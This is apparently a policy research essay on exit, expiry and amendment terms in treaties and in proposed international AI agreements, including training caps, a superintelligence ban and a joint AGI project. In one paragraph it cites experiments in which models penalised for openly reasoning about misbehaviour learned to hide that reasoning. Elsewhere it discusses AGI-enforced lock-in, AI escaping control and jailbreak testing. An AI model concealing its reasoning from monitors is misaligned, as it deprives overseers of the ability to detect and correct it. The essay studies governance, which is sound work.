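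The treaty's permanence has lasted better than the accountability that was meant to accompany it. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has not taken effect. The review conferences of 2000 and 2010 agreed on further steps towards disarmament, but those of 2015, 2022 and 2026 agreed on nothing of substance. One or two governments were enough to block agreement each time. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States objected in 2015, Russia objected in 2022, and the United States and Iran could not settle their differences in 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks on disarmament. An early draft in 2026 affirmed that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear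 weapons indefinitely, but the United Nations record shows that the final version left this out. The next review is in 2031.

Experts still disagree about whether the members were right to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The Russian think tank PIR Center (2025) collected comments from 20 of them, most of whom approved of the decision. Jeffrey Knopf, an American professor, accepts that it left the other members with less leverage over the nuclear-weapon states. But he thinks that if they had extended the treaty for only 25 years, they would not have renewed it, and there might now be no such treaty. Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian foreign minister, calls the decision "a big mistake" and would have preferred a series of 25-year terms, which would have kept the parties under constant review.

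The two men are partly discussing different alternatives. A single extension would have been dangerous, because Article X(2) provided for only one such conference and set no procedure for renewing the treaty afterwards. With a series of terms that each began automatically unless a majority objected, the treaty could have survived the recent deadlocks, but the threat to end it would have put less pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. If each term had needed a new vote, both the pressure and the risk of losing the treaty would have been greater.

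### Expiry dates and adjustable limits

The European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired smoothly, though its 50-year term was a long time to wait for any mistake in it to lapse. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 and ended on 23 July 2002, as CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty* records. By then the European Community could take over coal and steel under its own treaty. Despite 50 years' notice, the coal and steel body's agreements with outside countries had no provision for its disappearance, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2002)330* (2002), so the governments had to decide what would become of them.

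New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments used the extension in 2021, and the limits lapsed in February 2026 with nothing to replace them. An expiry date ends a treaty whether it is useful or harmful, so it works best when the members can agree on a replacement in time or can manage without one.

A short first term can also make an agreement easier to reach. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments set Intelsat up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

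The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members correct the limits without ending or renegotiating the treaty. The members regularly assess the latest science, and any proposal to adjust the limits must reach them six months before they meet. If they try and fail to reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide for everyone. The original rule, as reproduced by the UN Environment Programme, required that majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. The current version instead requires a majority among developing countries and another among the rest, so neither group can impose a change on the other.

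The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is fast. The parties tightened the limits in London on 29 June 1990, and the change took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An amendment adopted at the same meeting to cover additional chemicals did not enter into force until August 1992, and it bound only the states that ratified it. Adjustments bind every party, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms this for the 1992 adjustments.

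The procedure can correct a limit that is too loose or too strict, but not a treaty whose basic aim is wrong. It also requires states to accept in advance that others may outvote them, which the protocol's withdrawal clause makes easier.

### Exit as protection against permanent error

Some people defend a right to leave as a last safeguard. They argue that an agreement may be mistaken from the start, or that a few members may come to run it for their own benefit and block any amendment. A member can leave without anyone's permission, so it still has that option when every collective remedy has failed.

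A withdrawal clause makes sound agreements easier to leave as well as bad ones. Many European governments concluded that the Energy Charter Treaty had turned out badly, but a government that calls a treaty mistaken may only mean that the treaty has become inconvenient. Rodrigo Duterte had an obvious personal reason to object to the International Criminal Court, and a leader in his position can use a withdrawal clause as easily as one with an honest objection.

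The claim about blocked amendments fits the NPT closely. Any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states, the same states that a stricter duty to disarm would restrain. The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can be designed to avoid this problem. Members have less need to leave when a balanced majority can change the rules and the evidence of error is good enough to persuade that majority.

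States are also less free to leave than the argument implies. Britain needed no permission to leave the EU, but leaving was expensive. Ukraine could not lawfully leave the landmine convention during the war that made it want to leave. A poor state that depends on an organisation's money may be unable to use the same legal right that a rich state has. Individual correction therefore works best for states strong enough to manage alone, which often also have the most influence over amendments.

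Even a successful exit may correct little. A state that left the NPT in protest at slow disarmament would be free to build its own nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes would still have theirs. The treaty would also lose a critic, which is why Hirschman worried about easy exit. But a departure may help reform if the state that leaves was the main obstacle to it.

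The most serious objection concerns irreversible acts. A later government of Trinidad and Tobago could rejoin the American Convention on Human Rights, but it could not bring back the men the country hanged after leaving. When a treaty forbids an irreversible act, staying in keeps more choices open than leaving does. Although a right to leave makes an agreement easier to correct, it can also let a member make mistakes that no later government can reverse.

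### Weighing the two risks

Suppose an agreement has a 20 per cent chance of being mistaken, and being stuck in it would then do its members 50 units of harm. An exit right that prevented all of this harm would be worth 20 per cent of 50, or 10 units.

There is an 80 per cent chance that the agreement is sound. In that case its collapse would cost 200. If the exit right made collapse certain, the expected loss would be 80 per cent of 200, or 160. The right is therefore worth having only if it raises the chance of collapse by less than 10 divided by 160, which is 6.25 percentage points. In general, the limit is

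(chance of a mistake × cost of being stuck) ÷ (chance the agreement is sound × cost of collapse)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 6.25 points |
| Chance of a mistake is 10 per cent | 2.8 points |
| Chance of a mistake is 40 per cent | 16.7 points |
| Being stuck costs 500 | 62.5 points |
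| Collapse costs 2,000 | 0.6 points |
| Exit removes only half the cost of being stuck | 3.1 points |
| Members have a 60 per cent chance of correcting the mistake together | 2.5 points |

The last two rows matter because the original figures overstate the value of exit. Those figures are based on the assumption that leaving would solve the whole problem and nothing else would. An exit right is less valuable when members have good collective tools, or when leaving frees one member while the others go on suffering.

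The length of time the harm lasts can change the answer even more. If a mistaken agreement does 5 units of harm a year, a total of 50 means being stuck in it for ten years. Over a century the total would be 500, and an exit right would be worth a much larger risk of collapse. But the damage from a collapse might also last for a century, and if both harms grow tenfold, the limit returns to 6.25 points.

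The calculation leaves out states that would refuse to join without a right to leave. It also treats the chance of collapse as known, although there is little evidence on whether one withdrawal leads to others. A notice period long enough for the remaining members to respond would make collapse less likely and less damaging.

### Agreements that AI could enforce for ever

A determined government can abandon almost any treaty, with or without a withdrawal clause, which has so far limited the harm of being stuck in one. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove that limit.

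In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that such an institution would be feasible, but don't predict that anyone will create one.

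Past institutions changed partly because their leaders died, their officials had aims of their own, and rebels or foreign armies overthrew them. AI systems need not age, and their operators could keep identical copies in many places. If a system's goals seemed to be drifting, an institution could start up an original copy and ask it to judge. It could also ask many copies the same question and follow the majority. Loyal AI systems could do the work of soldiers and police, so the institution would not depend on people who might change sides.

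In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill extends this idea to treaties. Two countries could agree that all their military and law-enforcement AI would obey the treaty between them. Each would need to check the other's systems, which would require a much better understanding of how AI works internally than anyone has now. In principle, the treaty could then bind both countries indefinitely.

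The attraction is that each country could trust the other's promise. MacAskill thinks some treaties of this kind would benefit both sides by sparing them the losses of war and economic conflict, though he adds that they need not last forever. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could solve commitment problems between states with very different values, perhaps by permanently enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protecting basic human rights. They also note that some stability may be needed to stop someone else from permanently imposing bad values.

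The danger is lock-in, where even the people living under an arrangement can no longer change it. (Finnveden and colleagues define the word more broadly, as an event after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely.) An enforced treaty would preserve its drafters' errors along with their good ideas. It would also preserve any mistake in the AI's understanding of the treaty, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to give such systems exactly the intended goals. In an extreme case, an institution might suppress philosophical inquiry to keep its values from changing.

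This would give the wording of a treaty far more force than it has today. If AI systems controlled the soldiers and the police on both sides, a government that wanted to leave without permission might have nobody to carry out its orders. The same systems could also enforce a withdrawal clause or an amendment procedure. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

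In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power could last for ever, since it would probably meet competing alien civilisations in about a billion years. That would not help people living under a bad arrangement before then. His stronger objection is that MacAskill's earlier remedy for lock-in, a central power able to hold back change and limit competition between values for a while, could itself become permanent.

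MacAskill more recently proposed that major new laws and institutions should expire after, for instance, 20 years unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Because AI could make society change much faster, MacAskill suggests the term could instead end after computers had done a set amount of work.

MacAskill's own analysis suggests how an expiry date could fail. He describes a world government whose leaders can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A 20-year term would not protect against leaders who could use the first 19 years to make sure nobody could refuse renewal.

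## Exit terms in existing and proposed AI agreements

Governments have not yet written anything like the self-enforcing treaties that Finnveden and MacAskill describe. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is an ordinary treaty that is easy to leave. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty with that aim.

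### The Council of Europe's convention

Article 35 of the Council of Europe's AI convention allows any party to leave at any time, without giving reasons, by writing to the organisation's Secretary General (Council of Europe, 2024). The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a letter that arrived on 10 January would release the state on 1 May. A state can also withdraw a single territory on the same notice if it has named that territory in a declaration. By contrast, Denmark needed the consent of every other member of the European Communities to withdraw Greenland.

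No state has used these rights, because the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

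The short notice period would probably do little harm to other countries. The convention does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt national security work, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. A state would therefore gain almost no military or technical head start by leaving. As with the human rights courts, the people most likely to lose protection are those living in the departing state.

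A government can also loosen some of its duties without leaving. Each party declares how it will deal with private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change this declaration at any time. Amending the convention is much harder because every party must accept the change. A state expelled from the Council of Europe remains a party to the convention, although the other parties may restrict its role in their meetings. Russia, by contrast, ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights six months after its expulsion from the Council.

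The EU's AI Act also binds many countries, but it is EU legislation, not a treaty. A member state that dislikes it must either persuade the others to change it or leave the Union under Article 50. No binding agreement yet limits how powerful AI systems may become, and efforts to reach one are at a very early stage, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

### How a limit on training might end

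Finke imagines an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. NATO's members and China have joined, but some states with weaker but not negligible AI industries have not. No party can switch off another's data centres, so a government that cheated would risk little except damage to its reputation. Finke also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

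AI would still improve under such a cap through better data and algorithms. The parties could raise the cap in steps as the danger fell, until it no longer restricted anyone. Finke looked for a model in earlier arms control and environmental treaties, but found none that specified what its members had to achieve before it ended. Their exit clauses mainly deal with a state that wants to leave while the treaty is still in force.

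Finke rates seven possible conditions for relaxing the cap on four criteria, listed here in order of importance. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe, even when companies try to manipulate the result. Preservation of sovereignty means leaving governments a plausible way out if they change their minds. Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

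| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
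| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

With no condition, the cap would last until all parties agreed to end it. Finke thinks a state might still plead a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider was about to overtake the members. That plea would probably fail, because the Vienna Convention excludes changes the parties foresaw, and negotiators would almost certainly have discussed this one. A fixed time limit is easier to apply, but it would expire whether or not AI had become safe. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could also prepare larger training runs.

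Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option with a high rating for accuracy. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen far enough, but governments might weigh unemployment against loss of control differently from the experts. A narrower test could require an AI system that resists misuse. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system give harmful answers. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The result of such a test could therefore depend on who did the testing.

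A period without AI incidents is weaker evidence. The systems in use under the cap might be much less dangerous than later ones, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Finke's medium rating for accuracy seems generous. A global AI project could reduce the pressure to race, but if the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing.

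Three of these ideas also appear in a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, published in 2025. According to Finke, the draft's conditions for ending the restrictions include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI are effective, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously.

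The remaining option is to impose the cap first and write the conditions later. Governments also protected the ozone layer in stages, agreeing on research in 1985 and on binding limits two years later. Finke would instead start with the limits, because AI is advancing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

### A five-year term and four months' notice

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic social effects and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

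This arrangement favours governments that want the cap to end. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, one such government could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the cap to lapse. This veto is hard to reconcile with putting accuracy first. Finke suggests the parties could instead let a chosen group of members approve the next phase. That would help only if the group left out the governments most likely to obstruct it.

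The four months come from a scenario in which an outside state has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members want to be free of the cap by the time it finishes, so that they can stay ahead. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months and the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre at about four. With 12 months' notice, the members could still be under the cap eight months after the outsider's data centre opened.

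Finke's calculation therefore gives a maximum notice period, chosen to suit a member that needs to leave quickly. The members that stay would want a longer one. If they needed twelve months to respond, as in the earlier model of notice periods, four months' notice would give the departing state an eight-month head start. After the discount for delay, the head start would be worth about 61, more than the 50 the state would lose in cooperation, so it would gain by leaving. The others could reduce the head start by immediately giving notice themselves, but the agreement would then collapse.

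Finke accepts that the figure would need to change if data centres became faster to build, or if members could monitor chips well enough to detect an outsider's plans early. The withdrawal clause would also have to cover future threats, because an outsider that has only begun building a data centre has not yet trained anything. The wording of the NPT's Article X does not cover such threats.

If no capable state remained outside the agreement, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, because the main reason for having one would be gone. The five-year term would still limit how long anyone was bound. Finke also cites the controversial use of withdrawal clauses in the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The naval treaty is weak support for having no exit, since Japan lawfully ended it for all five powers by giving notice. The paper's appendix gives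 the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three, but the four-month recommendation does not depend on this figure.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Finke's agreement relies mostly on reputation to make governments comply. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes building compliance into the AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that governments use. An agent would follow its government's instructions unless they breached a particular treaty. Governments could then trust one another's promises with fewer intrusive inspections. The design would also restrain agents that might otherwise break a treaty uninstructed because they judged it would help their government.

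Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or rulings by a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach, refuse if the risk was above an agreed level, and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative. To save computing power, agents could reserve the full analysis for doubtful cases or reuse reasoning from similar cases.

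Legal skill is probably a smaller obstacle than trust. At the 2025 Jessup competition, where law students argue a fictional international case, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, although judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organisation. Trust is harder to establish because an agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. In experiments the article cites, researchers penalised models for openly reasoning about misbehaviour, and the models learned to hide that reasoning. Each government would also need proof that the other was not giving forbidden work to unrestricted agents in another department.

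*Treaty-Following AI* raises withdrawal as an open question. It does discuss reservations, which can leave states with different duties under the same treaty, and finds that agents could handle these if they knew which version bound their own state. The same principle suggests how agents should handle withdrawal. They are not parties to the treaty and have no separate duties under it, so they should stop applying it when it stops binding their state, which is when the withdrawal takes effect, not when the government announces it. Until then, they should keep refusing orders that would violate the treaty, which would make it harder for a departing state to start prohibited work during the notice period. Afterwards, they should still respect any surviving obligations.

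Someone would have to tell the agents that their state had left the treaty. If the government could do this alone, it could release them with a false message, but if the other parties had to confirm the exit, they could keep the agents bound by refusing. A disputed notice would be especially difficult because an agent deciding whether to obey an order the treaty forbids would need a definite answer. Governments have left North Korea's status under the NPT unsettled since 2003. A treaty of this kind should therefore specify who confirms a withdrawal and which rules apply during a dispute.

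A government could also avoid the whole procedure by replacing its agents with unrestricted ones, so the promise is only as strong as the controls that prevent such a replacement. The article suggests that treaty-following agents could make promises to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable". The treaty would have to list those promises among the obligations that survive withdrawal, or a state could end them by leaving.

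### Intelsat and a joint AI project

Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill consider an agreement among countries to build AGI together in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had about 60 per cent of the votes, and the interim terms guaranteed it would keep a majority. The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. Its allies expected their bargaining position to improve as the American technical lead shrank, and it did. The permanent terms of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from the American company that had run it.

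A promise to renegotiate was more useful to the European members than a right to leave. They had considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. With AGI, waiting to renegotiate might instead strengthen the leading country. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control if its dominance were growing.

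Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty in plain English. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The terms would again be interim, with permanent ones due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft sets no penalty for missing this deadline, and by then the allies might be negotiating with a country that already controlled most of the project.

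Votes would depend on equity, and amendments would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent but could not vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could amend the treaty alone. The accompanying proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that rule.

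The draft has no withdrawal clause, so the Vienna Convention's default rule against leaving unilaterally would apply. Even a member that left lawfully would face a heavy penalty for building AGI alone, because the project would exclude non-members from AI-related trade if they trained models using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without its permission. A former member would therefore face much the same limit as before, but would no longer have a vote.

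Forethought's proposal relies more on technical safeguards against a sudden American departure. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and all the founding governments would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its AI models and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards could restrain a government that ignored the treaty, which a withdrawal clause cannot do. But if any one government could use the switches alone, it could also threaten to shut down the project to win concessions from the others.

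## Whether AI agreements should include a right to leave

Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AGI project has no withdrawal clause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide ban on superintelligence, led by the United States and China. It has a withdrawal clause, but any state that used it would have to give up its AI chips. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

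A member of the superintelligence ban may leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the NPT. During those 12 months it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other members may still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

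### The case for a right to leave

The United States would probably refuse to join a binding cap on AI training that had no withdrawal clause. In 1963 its negotiators insisted on such a clause in the test ban treaty because the Senate might otherwise have rejected the treaty. A cap needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

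Senators asked to approve a cap on AI would want a lawful exit they could point to, even if a powerful state can abandon any treaty without a withdrawal clause. The European Community kept gaining members for half a century without such a clause, but it offered them a large market, whereas a cap mainly requires states to give something up.

Knowledge of AI is also changing too fast for permanent terms. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much computing power makes a training run dangerous. Their limit would rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 trained with about four times the permitted computing power. If such models proved harmless, members of the ban would be giving up a great deal for no benefit.

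Adjustable limits like those of the Montreal Protocol would correct this mistake for everyone, not just for a state that left. The draft lets a technical body change the thresholds and requires a review conference every three years. But an executive council, at first only the United States and China, can veto those changes and must agree unanimously on any amendment. Either country could therefore keep a mistaken limit in place, and the other would want a right to leave.

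The two leading powers could also capture the council and use it to hold back everyone else's AI long after the danger had passed. Other members may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. Daßler and colleagues' model suggests that a right to leave would restrain the leading powers only if they wanted the weaker members to stay. Under this draft, a small state that left would lose its chips and remain exposed to attack, so its threat to leave would have little effect. Seats on the council would protect small states better than a right to leave.

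The remaining argument is that open exit is safer than secret cheating. Finke expects violations to become more likely if an agreement leaves governments too little sovereignty. Cheating is less tempting when detection is likely, as it probably is for large computing projects. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the plan, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Research on better algorithms is harder to detect because it doesn't need a large data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and resident auditors to detect it.

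A modest chance of detection might be enough to deter a cautious government. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers. With its illustrative figures, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time makes cheating no better than complying. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which is far too often if success could endanger everyone. An exit right would not remove this problem, since a state can cheat first and leave later, as North Korea did.

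### The case against

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere could lead to human extinction. If they are right, one departure could leave everyone else permanently unable to correct a mistake. Even a small increase in the chance of collapse would then outweigh the benefits of a right to leave, by the earlier calculation of the two risks.

Supporters of an exit right can reply that a ban on leaving does not physically stop a state from leaving, and that states outside the agreement could cause the same harm. They can also argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to leave. This last point is weak, because a government might think the danger is exaggerated or believe that only its own scientists could control the technology.

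A ban on leaving would at least keep the state legally bound, so the others could respond if it broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues try to preserve this ability to respond after a lawful exit by invoking the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That basis is weaker because many lawyers doubt that self-defence covers a threat that is still developing.

A withdrawal clause could also invite threats to leave. In a two-power agreement, each member is indispensable and could demand concessions for staying. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5 and a race at 1.0, before the cost of monitoring. A country whose departure started a race would therefore lose 1.5, so its threat would be a bluff. But its rival would also lose 1.5 and might make concessions rather than risk a race. A government that expected to win the race could credibly threaten to leave.

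Omitting the withdrawal clause would not remove this leverage, since either power could still threaten to leave. A difficult exit procedure would weaken the threat if the state followed it. The objection is therefore stronger against a right to leave that is easy to use than against withdrawal rights in general.

### Three, four and twelve months' notice

Opponents can also argue that AI development may outrun any notice period. To test this, suppose a state gives notice that it will leave an agreement that caps AI training. Assume that the other members need 12 months to respond, by improving their defences or restarting their own programmes, and that the departing state needs eight months to develop a forbidden model once it has a suitable data centre.

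A state without a data centre must build one first, which the cap does not prohibit. The example allows 12 months for this, the shortest planned time Finke cites for a gigawatt-scale site. Most projects take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

AI development is getting faster. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR based this estimate on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed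 the benchmarks, and that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

If the departing state's developers also worked twice as fast, their eight months would become four. This simplifies METR's finding, because faster progress does not necessarily halve the length of a training run. Construction would still take 12 months, since better AI research does not speed up building work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that the time between planning and using a model will grow as projects get larger.

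The table shows how many months after the notice the forbidden model would be ready.

| Situation | 3 months' notice | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre ready, development starts on exit | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| Same, at double speed | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Construction starts on the day of notice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Same, at double speed | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Data centre ready, secret development from the day of notice | 8 | 8 | 8 |
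| Same, at double speed | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the state already has a data centre, four months' notice gives the others exactly the 12 months they need if development runs at the old speed. At double speed, they get only eight months before the model is ready. Twelve months' notice is long enough at either speed, and would be even if development took no time, provided the state didn't start until it had left. The claim that AI could develop too quickly for any notice period is therefore too strong.

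If the state secretly starts on the day it gives notice, however, the length of the notice period doesn't matter. Faster development makes this case much worse by cutting the other states' time to respond from eight months to four. The length also doesn't matter if the state has to build a data centre first, but then even three months' notice is enough, because construction alone takes as long as the response.

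Development may more than double in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers may need to work about ten times faster to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas become harder to find. She expects better AI to speed researchers up further. If the pace doubled again, the secret project would take two months.

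A notice period that is long enough at first may also become too short as chips accumulate. Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, although neither country uses it to develop stronger AI. A rival that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap between their models would stay the same. The starting figure comes from a scenario, not a measurement, but the direction of the change follows from the growth in computing power. Negotiators could respond by limiting the number of chips or by lengthening the notice period as the stock grows.

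### Whether the clause matters much

A third view is that access to chips and the reactions of other countries determine whether a country benefits from leaving, so the wording of the clause hardly matters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which few governments could afford. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could keep running existing AI services on monitored chips, while export controls would keep chips from non-members. Most members that left would therefore lose AI services and have no realistic chance of building something better.

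Brexit gives this view some support, because Britain's dependence on EU trade explains the economic terms of its exit better than Article 50 does. A state considering leaving an AI agreement would also have to ask whether its departure would restart the race, since it might gain very little if the others could resume development quickly.

The argument is weakest for the United States and China, whose departure would matter most. Both already have large AI companies and many data centres. A withdrawal clause can also determine who has access to chips after an exit, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. A clause that only sets a notice period might therefore make little difference, but it could matter a great deal if it also controls the departing state's computers.

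### Ways to restrict an exit right

The timing example suggests that inspection during the notice period would be more useful than extending it by a few months. Inspectors could see whether the departing state had started training early, so the notice period would give the others real warning. But the state would have to open sensitive computer systems to countries that might soon be its rivals, and *Treaty-Following AI* treats such intrusive monitoring as a major obstacle to AI agreements. The financial cost is a smaller obstacle, since the monitoring hardware would come to perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre, according to the interview about Plan A.

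North Korea had already expelled international inspectors when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. An AI agreement could discourage this by pausing the notice period whenever a state shut inspectors out. The state would remain bound by the agreement, and the other parties would know that something was wrong.

Removing the departing state's chips offers stronger protection, but a government determined to leave may refuse to hand them over. Scher and colleagues therefore mention measures that would not need its cooperation. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. They could also use chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, or build data centres in third countries. Under Plan A, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Each could then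 destroy the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

These measures would be hard to negotiate because each side would give its rival the power to cripple part of its economy. A false alarm or a hacker might also trigger a switch. France's plan to recover equipment under the NPT is a poor precedent, since it would have taken little from North Korea. A milder rule would let the departing state keep its chips under monitoring and run existing models. An honest government would lose less by leaving, but the others would have to trust the monitors for longer.

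Independent experts could also review the state's reasons. Letting them reject those reasons might expose a pretext and delay a dangerous exit, but it would deter the powerful states whose membership matters most from joining. The Security Council's deadlock over North Korea shows how a political reviewer can fail. States would more easily accept an advisory opinion issued within 30 days. Some likely reasons would be simple to check, such as a claim that a country outside the agreement was building a large data centre. Epoch AI already uses satellite pictures and permits to work out when construction took place at American sites. Experts would find it much harder to settle a claim that advanced AI had become safe.

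Obligations that continue after withdrawal are better suited to knowledge than to hardware, because a former member cannot return what its scientists have learned. The agreement could still require it to keep shared models secret and report serious accidents. These duties would be a small burden for an honest state, but enforcing them could be difficult, as the International Criminal Court found with Burundi. Duties that last very long can also provoke resistance, as the Energy Charter Treaty's 20-year rule did in the EU. If a training cap continued for 20 years after withdrawal, the right to leave would be almost worthless.

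If an AI agreement expired unless members renewed it, an unhappy member could force a review without leaving. But if renewal requires unanimity, the agreement may end with nothing to replace it, as New START did. Renewing it automatically unless a set majority objects would reduce this risk but make a mistaken agreement harder to end.

Gan's model gives a reason to schedule reviews early. As the rival needs less time to catch up, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. With his illustrative figures, cooperation stops being worth that expense after 18.9 months of a planned 36-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Plan A's pause would last five years, so its members would probably need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or new terms along the way.

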